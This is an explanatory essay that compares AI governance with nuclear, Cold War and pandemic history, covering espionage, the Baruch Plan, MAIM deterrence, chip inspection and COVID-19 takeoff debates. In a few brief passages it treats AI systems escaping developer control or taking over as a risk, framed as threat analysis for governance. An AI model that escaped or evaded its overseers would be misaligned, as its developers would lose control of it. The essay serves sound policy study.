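The Manhattan Project tried much harder to keep its secrets. About 500,000 people worked on it at some point. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided information so that most of them knew little, and put the main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos.

Soviet spies obtained information about the bomb project despite efforts to keep it secret. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the British report at about the time American scientists first saw it. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and by March 1943 Soviet scientists knew from espionage that reactors could make it for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British mission, supplied very detailed information on the plutonium bomb's design. One Soviet estimate put all the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages. The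 Soviet Union was then an ally, and its recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than offers of money.

Ord concludes that research on AI safety has to proceed alongside research on capability. Some people have suggested that developers should first make AI more powerful and then work out safety and control shortly before it reaches general intelligence. This plan requires the leading developer to have a comfortable lead at that point. But key ideas leaked from Los Alamos within roughly two months to two years, despite wartime security. A company in peacetime would probably keep secrets no better, so its rivals would be close behind and it would have almost no time to spend on safety.

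Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it had unusual help from communist sympathisers abroad. He replies that a commitment to open technology might motivate leakers in a similar way.

Another difficulty, as Ord's own table of dates shows, is that the ideas leaked within months but rivals took years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took until 1952. Both still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and Ord reports the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme only one or two years. So the inference to AI depends on what leaks. A rival who learns of a better training method still needs chips, but one who steals a finished model's weights largely escapes that limit, and in that case Ord's warning may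 be too mild. A long lead also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. The United States had four years, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

Secrecy also distorted the American government's judgement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a GovAI study of the years 1943 to 1951, describe how Groves won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked access to the facts. He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and President Truman believed him. Part of Groves's confidence came from an effort to buy up the world's uranium, and because that effort was also secret, few people could question it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that officials should weigh any extension of secrecy carefully and bring outsiders with different views into the discussion.

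### Whether the air would burn

Secrecy caused another problem, which AI writers discuss more than almost any other detail of the project. In the summer of 1942, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying how a fission explosion might set off a much larger fusion explosion. Teller noticed that the heat would exceed anything previously known on Earth and might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

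The group did more calculations and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions. German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg never gave a final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could run out of control.

Ord praises the Americans for checking but criticises how they did it. Nobody outside the project reviewed the work, and the people doing the calculations were eager to build a bomb. As evidence that they could have been wrong, Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got three times that, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They made this mistake even though they had spent longer on the calculation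 than on the earlier one and knew more about fusion by then. Ord suggests that the project could have kept its secrecy and still assigned a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding and a separate group to analyse the problem independently.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a newsletter essay, defends the physicists. It quotes an interview in which Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, says he was completely certain at the time of the first test. If his certainty was justified, the episode is an example of good practice, because someone raised an alarming possibility and experts took it seriously and ruled it out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), by contrast, describes a small risk that the project accepted because it believed it was in a race.

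Castle Bravo shows that these scientists could make a large error, but not that they made one in 1942, when they were asking whether a reaction would die out even under assumptions that favored it. Ord's point about outside review holds whether or not they did. The more important difference for AI is that the physicists had a theory they could use to calculate the risk. They knew how much energy the reaction would release and roughly how fast that energy would be lost. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation of whether a new AI system will try to escape its developers' control, so AI developers could follow all of Ord's recommendations and still not reach the certainty that Bethe described.

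### The offer to give up the bomb

Some scientists tried to prevent an arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate joint control. Churchill refused. Accounts differ on whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, which matters to people who hope that one eminent scientist can change a president's mind. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced him, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

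After Hiroshima the idea of international control spread quickly. In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote its plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with military uses. Countries could still run power plants on fuel that the Authority supplied. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no one country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last, in stages.

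Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. His version left mining and refining to private industry, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Baruch told the UN on 14 June 1946 that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes the speech and calls the plan revolutionary. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, under which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and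 Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control got so far. They give four reasons: the public feared the bomb and expected great things from atomic energy, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, the United States was already building new international institutions, and the scientists had organised themselves. But much of the support was shallow. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department. Others wanted credit for trying, and expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his influential case for international control just before he retired, when he had little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of ambitious proposals look for officials who are about to leave office.

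Zaidi and Dafoe also think the Baruch Plan would have failed for any one of several reasons. Any sequence of steps would favour one side at first. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch asked it to show both before the game began. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets to American bombers. Stalin was in any case committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought they would stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan. Agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides.

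People who write about AI tend to choose one of these causes. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay also posted on LessWrong, concludes that agreements with dictatorships are especially hard and that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single world monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends agreements that make doing so politically easier. Those who blame the appearance of American dominance recommend fairer terms. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, fixing any one of these problems in 1946 would have left the others in place, so the case gives little reason to expect any single remedy to be enough for AI.

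### Where the comparison is weak

Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven ways AI today differs from nuclear technology in the 1940s. Some of these differences have at least a partial answer in the same history.

| Difference | Zaidi and Dafoe's point | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | Companies lead AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology | A state-run AI project would narrow the gap |
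| Secrecy | AI research is more public and international | Basic nuclear science was public too, and spies obtained much of the rest |
| Economic impact and spread | AI already has many uses and lower barriers to entry | None; restrictions on AI would cost more |
| Visibility of the risk | The danger of a bomb is easier to understand | This was not so before 1939, when Szilárd's warning rested on speculation |
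| Difficulty of safety | Bombs and reactors are not complex adaptive systems | None; nuclear history may make accidents look too manageable |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and control supplies more easily | Monitoring was hard in the 1940s as well, and the first Soviet test surprised Washington |
| Strategic value | Extra nuclear weapons eventually add little, while AI has no obvious limit | None |
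| Aftermath of war | A catastrophic war had just ended | None; the war helped win support for control |
| Visible harm | The world had seen Hiroshima | A limited AI disaster might have the same effect, if one came in time |
| Great-power relations | The negotiators were recent allies, but with incompatible economic systems | The difference cuts both ways |
| Information | Great powers knew less about each other | This should make agreement easier now |

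The unanswered differences mostly suggest that AI will be harder to control than the bomb, which was not controlled in time. The last two offer some hope, but Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, and their view that today's great powers have less opposed interests looks weaker now that the United States restricts exports of AI chips to China. They add that this was a single episode and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how officials reasoned and misjudged each other than from the final result.

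The list leaves out how the story directs readers' attention. The story is full of brilliant insiders who see the danger first, and Ord recommends Rhodes's popular history because it shows how much depended on individuals. Companies hardly appear, although contractors employed most of the project's workers, about 125,000 at the peak. The contractors worked for one customer, which decided what to build and whether to use it. AI companies choose their own products and sell them to the public, so competition for customers and pressure from investors affect safety in ways that the Manhattan Project can't illustrate. The bomb also had no ordinary users, so nothing in the story resembles a harm that builds slowly as millions of people come to depend on a product.

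Ord complicates the view of the bomb as a single decisive moment of technological change. Plutonium was about two million times as explosive, weight for weight, as the best earlier explosive, but TNT probably still gave more explosive power for the same cost. A conventional raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, more than died immediately at Hiroshima. The bomb's shock to morale and the arms race that followed were new. But anyone who expects AI to arrive as a single unmistakable event because the bomb did is relying on a simplified version of the case.

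### A Manhattan Project for AI

The atomic bomb project now also serves as a model for AI development. Since Aschenbrenner's essays, other writers have considered how a government project to build superintelligence might work and what could go wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario in which the US government takes control of the country's AI development, perhaps by merging the leading projects or backing one company, and tries to hold other countries back. Rivals might reasonably see this as an attempt to build a weapon. China could respond by joining the race in earnest or by threatening to sabotage the project.

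The 1940s offer some support for this worry. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for using or threatening force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a war-weary public and partly to practical limits. At the end of 1947, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs and did not know where many Soviet facilities were, though large data centres would be easier to find.

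*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also describes an advantage of centralisation. A government that controlled all the leading American projects would have fewer developers to coordinate if it later decided to slow down or stop, and it could redirect their work towards the technology needed to enforce a halt. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Its founders feared a German bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States kept building bombs after Japan surrendered.

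*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concentrates on the German threat, which turned out to be much smaller than the Allies believed. Germany had been ahead in some reactor experiments in 1942, but its scientists never made the case for a full-scale programme. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. The paper argues that Western observers have similarly overestimated Chinese AI in the past. It recommends that any American project devote substantial intelligence resources to measuring China's real progress, for example by tracking data centres' electricity use and chip smuggling. Ord is more forgiving of the original mistake, because a German monopoly would have been terrible and nobody could rule it out at the time. The two views are compatible, since joining the race may have been reasonable in 1941, but there was much better evidence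 on which to reconsider by late 1944, when American agents were following the troops across Europe to inspect the German programme.

*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. It suggests that pausing AI might likewise change little in the long run, except to let more competitors reach the same point together. This argument underrates how much the American project helped other countries. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after learning of the Allied work in 1942, and again after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and it copied an American design. If the United States had waited, its rivals would have lacked their best source of information and their strongest reason to hurry.

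## Cold War deterrence, treaties and inspection

The Soviet Union's 1949 atomic test ended the American monopoly on the bomb, and the problem became how two hostile states could both have it without using it. Many writers on AI governance start from this period. In their threat model, two governments, usually those of the United States and China, each fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage from AI. Either may then neglect safety to move faster, or attack before it falls too far behind. These writers also take their remedies from the Cold War, proposing threats that make a bid for dominance unattractive and treaties whose terms inspectors can check.

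### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastation in return. MAD depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of the victim's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list several other conditions that help MAD hold. The victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, its retaliation is almost sure to get through, and the attacker knows all this beforehand. The forbidden act, launching a nuclear weapon, is also unmistakable, and a major power can own such weapons for decades without provoking retaliation.

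*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic in a formula. Suppose a first strike costs I to mount and disarms the enemy with probability π, and that failure brings retaliation costing D. A strike is worth attempting only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is left out and D is 100, a government that is 90 percent sure of disarming its enemy will attack for a prize worth about 11, while one that is only 10 percent sure needs a prize worth 900. Weapons that can survive an attack lower π, the chance of disarming the enemy, so a government would need a larger prize to attack.

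In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, D does not affect a state's decision to wait or go ahead. A disaster would hit every country whoever caused it, and waiting does nothing to make a rival wait, so even a much worse disaster would give a state no further reason to wait. This result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also uses a formal model, finds that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest, and that this becomes more likely as governments come to see loss of control as more harmful. It finds little scope for such a moratorium at present, and lists the lack of any way to verify one as one obstacle.

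*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to penalise racing through a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The United States and China would deter each other. Rivals would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to hostilities beyond AI. The early steps would give the target a chance to back down.

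*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives three conditions for deterrence to work. First, governments must believe that a rival with sole access to superintelligence could dominate them completely, since otherwise they would not risk a conflict to stop it. Second, they must be able to recognise a dangerous project in time. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that this would produce superintelligence within months to years. Third, the projects must stay vulnerable. They are vulnerable today because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic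 escalation, and to discuss red lines and accept inspections.

### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD feature by feature and find that most of what made nuclear deterrence stable is missing or uncertain under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to nearly every point.

| What MAD relies on | Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's response |
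|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no single step seems to justify an attack | Autonomous AI research is a usable line, and vague threats can deter too |
| A visible attack | Developers might hide or disperse their data centres, and outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities | Intelligence agencies already have reason to watch, and inspections would help |
| A known attacker | AI could disguise who was responsible | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
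| A second strike that survives | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack | MAIM acts beforehand and doesn't rely on retaliation |
| A response that succeeds | Developers can rebuild data centres or train elsewhere | Delay is useful, and defences use up the target's resources |
| Weapons that stay under control | Advanced AI might escape control | This gives rivals, and even allies, a further reason to object |
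| Shared understanding | Governments don't yet think this way | They will adapt, as they did to MAD |

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises an objection to MAIM that doesn't depend on the comparison with MAD. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, and a state that defies the threat and is sabotaged loses about the same thing. The target might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Under MAD, by contrast, an attacker loses its cities, which is far worse than not attacking.

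MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could stop a determined government. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the small sample of tabletop exercises the essay mentions, covert sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. A rival would have to threaten targets outside AI to deter a government that expects to win or lose everything, which makes war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

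MIRI also finds the plan circular. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. The essay's solution is to draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more. This would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and would turn MAIM from a way of managing advanced AI development into a way of preventing it.

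Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of the criticisms by playing down the parallel with MAD, which they call "pedagogical". They say that MAIM is closer to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. This disposes of the complaint that MAIM lacks a second strike, but they also give up the best historical evidence for MAIM, the decades without a nuclear war, which suggest that threats of retaliation can work. Those decades don't show how nuclear powers would react to sabotage of projects they consider vital, and neither does the Iranian case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review raised the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

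Other strategists take nearly the opposite advice from the same history. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, and recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Both camps can find support in the Cold War, because the superpowers protected their missiles in silos and submarines but agreed in 1972 to leave their cities largely undefended against missile attack. The disagreement is partly about whether a data centre is more like a missile or a city. Either comparison could fit, because a data centre is a source of military power and also something a country would badly want to keep.

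Not everyone accepts the premise that superintelligence brings dominance. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. He recommends, among other things, that the leader in the race avoid overselling how much power AGI would bring it. MAIM depends on governments taking the prospect of dominance seriously, so promoting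 the theory could increase the fear it is meant to manage.

### An inspectorate for AI

During the Cold War, governments relied on both deterrence and agreements with inspections. They set up the IAEA in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. It is much weaker than the body American planners proposed in 1946, which would have owned the world's uranium.

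*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, check that each plant's layout matches its declared design, and keep some sites under surveillance. They rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret plants.

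The IAEA has no power to punish violators. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but enforcement then depends mostly on the major powers, as Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*. An agreement that gave inspectors extensive access to Iran took effect in 2016 and lost much of its force after the United States withdrew in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

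The IAEA nevertheless became the most popular model for an international AI body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited it as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023 (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also proposed a similar body. According to Wasil, an "IAEA for AI" would usually copy the agency by setting safety standards, inspecting developers, helping countries share information in an emergency and spreading the benefits of AI. In some versions, it would also track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

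Arms control specialists objected almost at once. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the model to work well. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises two of the usual objections, that private companies dominate AI and that inspectors can't safeguard software as they do nuclear material because it is intangible. Wasil adds that governments agreed on the danger of atomic weapons after seeing them used, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

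Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain more precisely why inspection would fail. They compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy. Nuclear energy occupies a small niche, so an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or its other industries. AI falls into what they call a "dead zone", where the same system may plan deliveries or direct drones. To check what a model is for, inspectors would need to examine its algorithms and training data, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would give up on controlling AI as such and instead have a "cartel" of leading states and companies mark military AI systems, for example with distinct hardware,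 so that rivals could recognise them.

Baker is more optimistic, because he would have inspectors check chips rather than software. His proposal covers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would contain a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of its activity, and inspectors would confirm that the mechanism was present and intact. If engineers could make this secure, private and affordable, an inspector could learn whether a developer had broken a rule without reading the developer's code. Much of the disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe therefore depends on whether engineers can meet those conditions, which Baker treats as an unsolved problem with promising approaches.

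For each likely difficulty with an AI treaty, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame something as hard. Countries may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. They may fear that inspectors will steal secrets, but American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. These precedents show that each difficulty is manageable, but they come from different agreements. An AI treaty might have to deal with all the difficulties together, among governments that care less about the danger.

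The strongest version of each kind of nuclear inspection has no known major failure, but earlier versions failed badly. The IAEA's original system focused on sites that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities, and came close to a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to look for hidden sites. Baker concludes that countries should set up a limited AI inspection system early, in a form they can strengthen after a scare. The Iraqi case was a warning shot, and it led to reform largely because an inspectorate already existed. But it was exposed by a war, so it is not good evidence that a weak inspection system will discover its own failures.

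### Chips and fissile material

Baker's plan works only if chips resemble uranium and plutonium in how scarce they are, how easily outsiders can detect them, and how far anyone can copy what they produce.

Very few companies make advanced chips, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this concentration is temporary. Export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China. The history of uranium gives their argument some support, since General Groves's uranium purchases did not delay the Soviet Union nearly as long as he expected. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink much from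 year to year. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore gradually stop covering the systems it was written for.

*Detectability.* Chips give off no radiation, and a training run produces nothing like the shock wave of a nuclear test. The international network built to detect nuclear tests has about 300 stations and picked up all six of North Korea's. A large data centre is easy to see, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping website. Inspectors would therefore have to find the chips and establish what they were being used for. MIRI points out that developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training, so a log of large training runs would miss some gains in capability.

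The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied without limit. Horowitz and Kahn add that companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available, and many developers already publish theirs for anyone to download. Chip controls can delay the first country or company to reach a capability, but they do much less to stop others from obtaining the resulting model later.

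A company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them, which American restrictions on exports to China had not prevented. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to networked data centres as a group,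 so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across several sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Uranium has never needed a rule like this because, even when a country pays a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, the enriched material has to be shipped, and officials can stop it at the border. With rented chips, only data travels. The American rule therefore has to regulate who the customer is and who ultimately owns the customer, and it leaves suppliers and data centre operators to find out. Those checks resemble a bank's checks on its clients more than an IAEA inspection. Renting does make government control easier in one way, because an operator can cut off a customer at any time, while uranium is hard to recover once delivered.

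The rule also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had stopped enforcing, including its export category for model weights. The United States has extended its control over chips but dropped its control over model weights, which are easier to copy.

### States, treaties and chokepoints

Like Cold War strategists, researchers who start from the Cold War tend to study two governments, the agreements between them, and the few materials or factories that both depend on. MAIM treats the American AI industry largely as something the US government can slow down, expose or defend. Yet MIRI suggests that a government may be less willing to intervene when private companies lead AI development, for fear of spoiling its own companies' chance of winning. Mueller expects companies to resist security measures that make them less efficient. The Cold War offers little guidance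 on these commercial pressures, because the people who ran missile bases did not face pressure from shareholders or product launches.

Horowitz and Kahn complain that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They give no evidence that the nuclear comparison has led anyone to neglect this practical work, although a newcomer might overlook it after reading the BlueDot course excerpts, which are all about states. Their argument also rests on the claim that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception, which is the case MAIM addresses.

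In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. It recommends comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which the worst harm comes from uncertain, cascading disruption of global systems. Its examples of such harm from AI include disinformation and political polarisation.

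MAIM can be criticized for presenting governments with a choice between dominating and being dominated, because leaders who see only those outcomes may accept almost any risk. Nuclear winter is a better analogy for harms that spread gradually through a society, but it is little help in understanding a government that has already decided to race. Such gradual harms also involve nothing an arms-control inspector could count, so their remedies would have to come from somewhere other than Cold War treaties.

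## Pandemics and dangerous biology

People who write about AI risk use examples from disease and biology for three purposes that are easy to confuse. Some treat COVID-19 as a test of how institutions respond to a growing danger. Some use engineered disease to show what a few malicious people might do with AI. Others ask whether AI developers could set limits on their own research, as biologists did at a 1975 conference.

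### COVID-19 as a test of institutions

Many researchers hope that AI will advance gradually, because people would then have time to notice problems and fix them. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned this hope in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Krakovna counts it as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

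Krakovna argued that a slow takeoff would offer three advantages, and that governments had the same advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. The first was the chance to learn from experience. Health authorities had dealt with SARS, but what they learned did not carry over well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Methods that work on less advanced AI may likewise fail on general AI.

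Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China. Most did neither, although both measures were cheap and the risk was widely recognised. Krakovna expected governments to do worse with AI, whose dangers are less tangible.

Finally, there was time to reach a consensus that the problem was serious, but people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, and those who wanted early action risked looking hysterical. Krakovna concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

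Rohin Shah replied that the pandemic differed from a slow takeoff in three ways. He thought COVID-19 brought many new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI systems became more powerful. He also expected more time to respond to AI. Most institutions acted on the virus within about two months, which was too slow for a pandemic but would be fast enough for AI if decision-makers had several years. Finally, he said developers could try to prevent a dangerous AI system from existing, but nobody could rule out new diseases.

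The argument about novelty is the weakest of the three. Another reader pointed out that governments had failed at familiar tasks too, and Shah agreed that this counted against it. The argument about time is stronger, but Shah qualified it by adding that AI may never produce the kind of acute crisis that made governments hurry in March 2020. On prevention, Krakovna answered that people can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security. That makes the two cases more alike than Shah suggested. It also means that a fair judgement of institutions would have to cover what they did to prevent pandemics in the decades before 2020, which the exchange hardly discusses.

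Matthew Barnett objected that the pandemic resembled a fast AI takeoff, not the slow one Krakovna had compared it to. The coronavirus went from irrelevant to overwhelming within months, as a powerful AI system would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. By contrast, it took months of careful data analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

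Krakovna responded that what governments did in 2020 is most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while how well they had prepared beforehand is most relevant to a slow one. This distinction improves on the original argument, because swine flu, Ebola and other outbreaks before 2020 could have prompted better preparation. Krakovna also doubted that visible effects would produce agreement about the danger, since someone with a household robot might reason that the fears must be overblown because the robot had never tried to take over the world.

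Krakovna returned to the subject after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Some failures had recurred. The British government delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant partly because it did not want to cancel Christmas, and several countries banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading there. But governments generally responded faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. Krakovna took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, and suggested that smaller AI disasters might have the same effect. Krakovna's original 2020 post circulated more widely than this follow-up.

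Others drew different lessons from COVID-19. One reader of the 2020 post predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that dangerous systems would easily find human allies. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that an engineered pathogen might spread everywhere before anyone could mount a defence, a point that would hold even if every government were competent. They cited the Omicron variant, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

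### A cult and a Soviet laboratory

Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the danger of AI-assisted pandemics with the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. The cult had turned to chemical weapons largely because its biological ones did not work.

Much of what outsiders know about that failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, describes the most extensive biological weapons programme that any non-state group is known to have run. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and spent millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. In the early 1990s the cult released what it believed to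 be deadly material around Tokyo several times, and apparently harmed nobody. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek attributes part of the failure to missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by working with living organisms and can't easily write down. The cult also made many mistakes, so a more careful group might get further. But the cult had so many problems, each enough to cause failure, that fixing any one of them would probably not have led to a successful attack.

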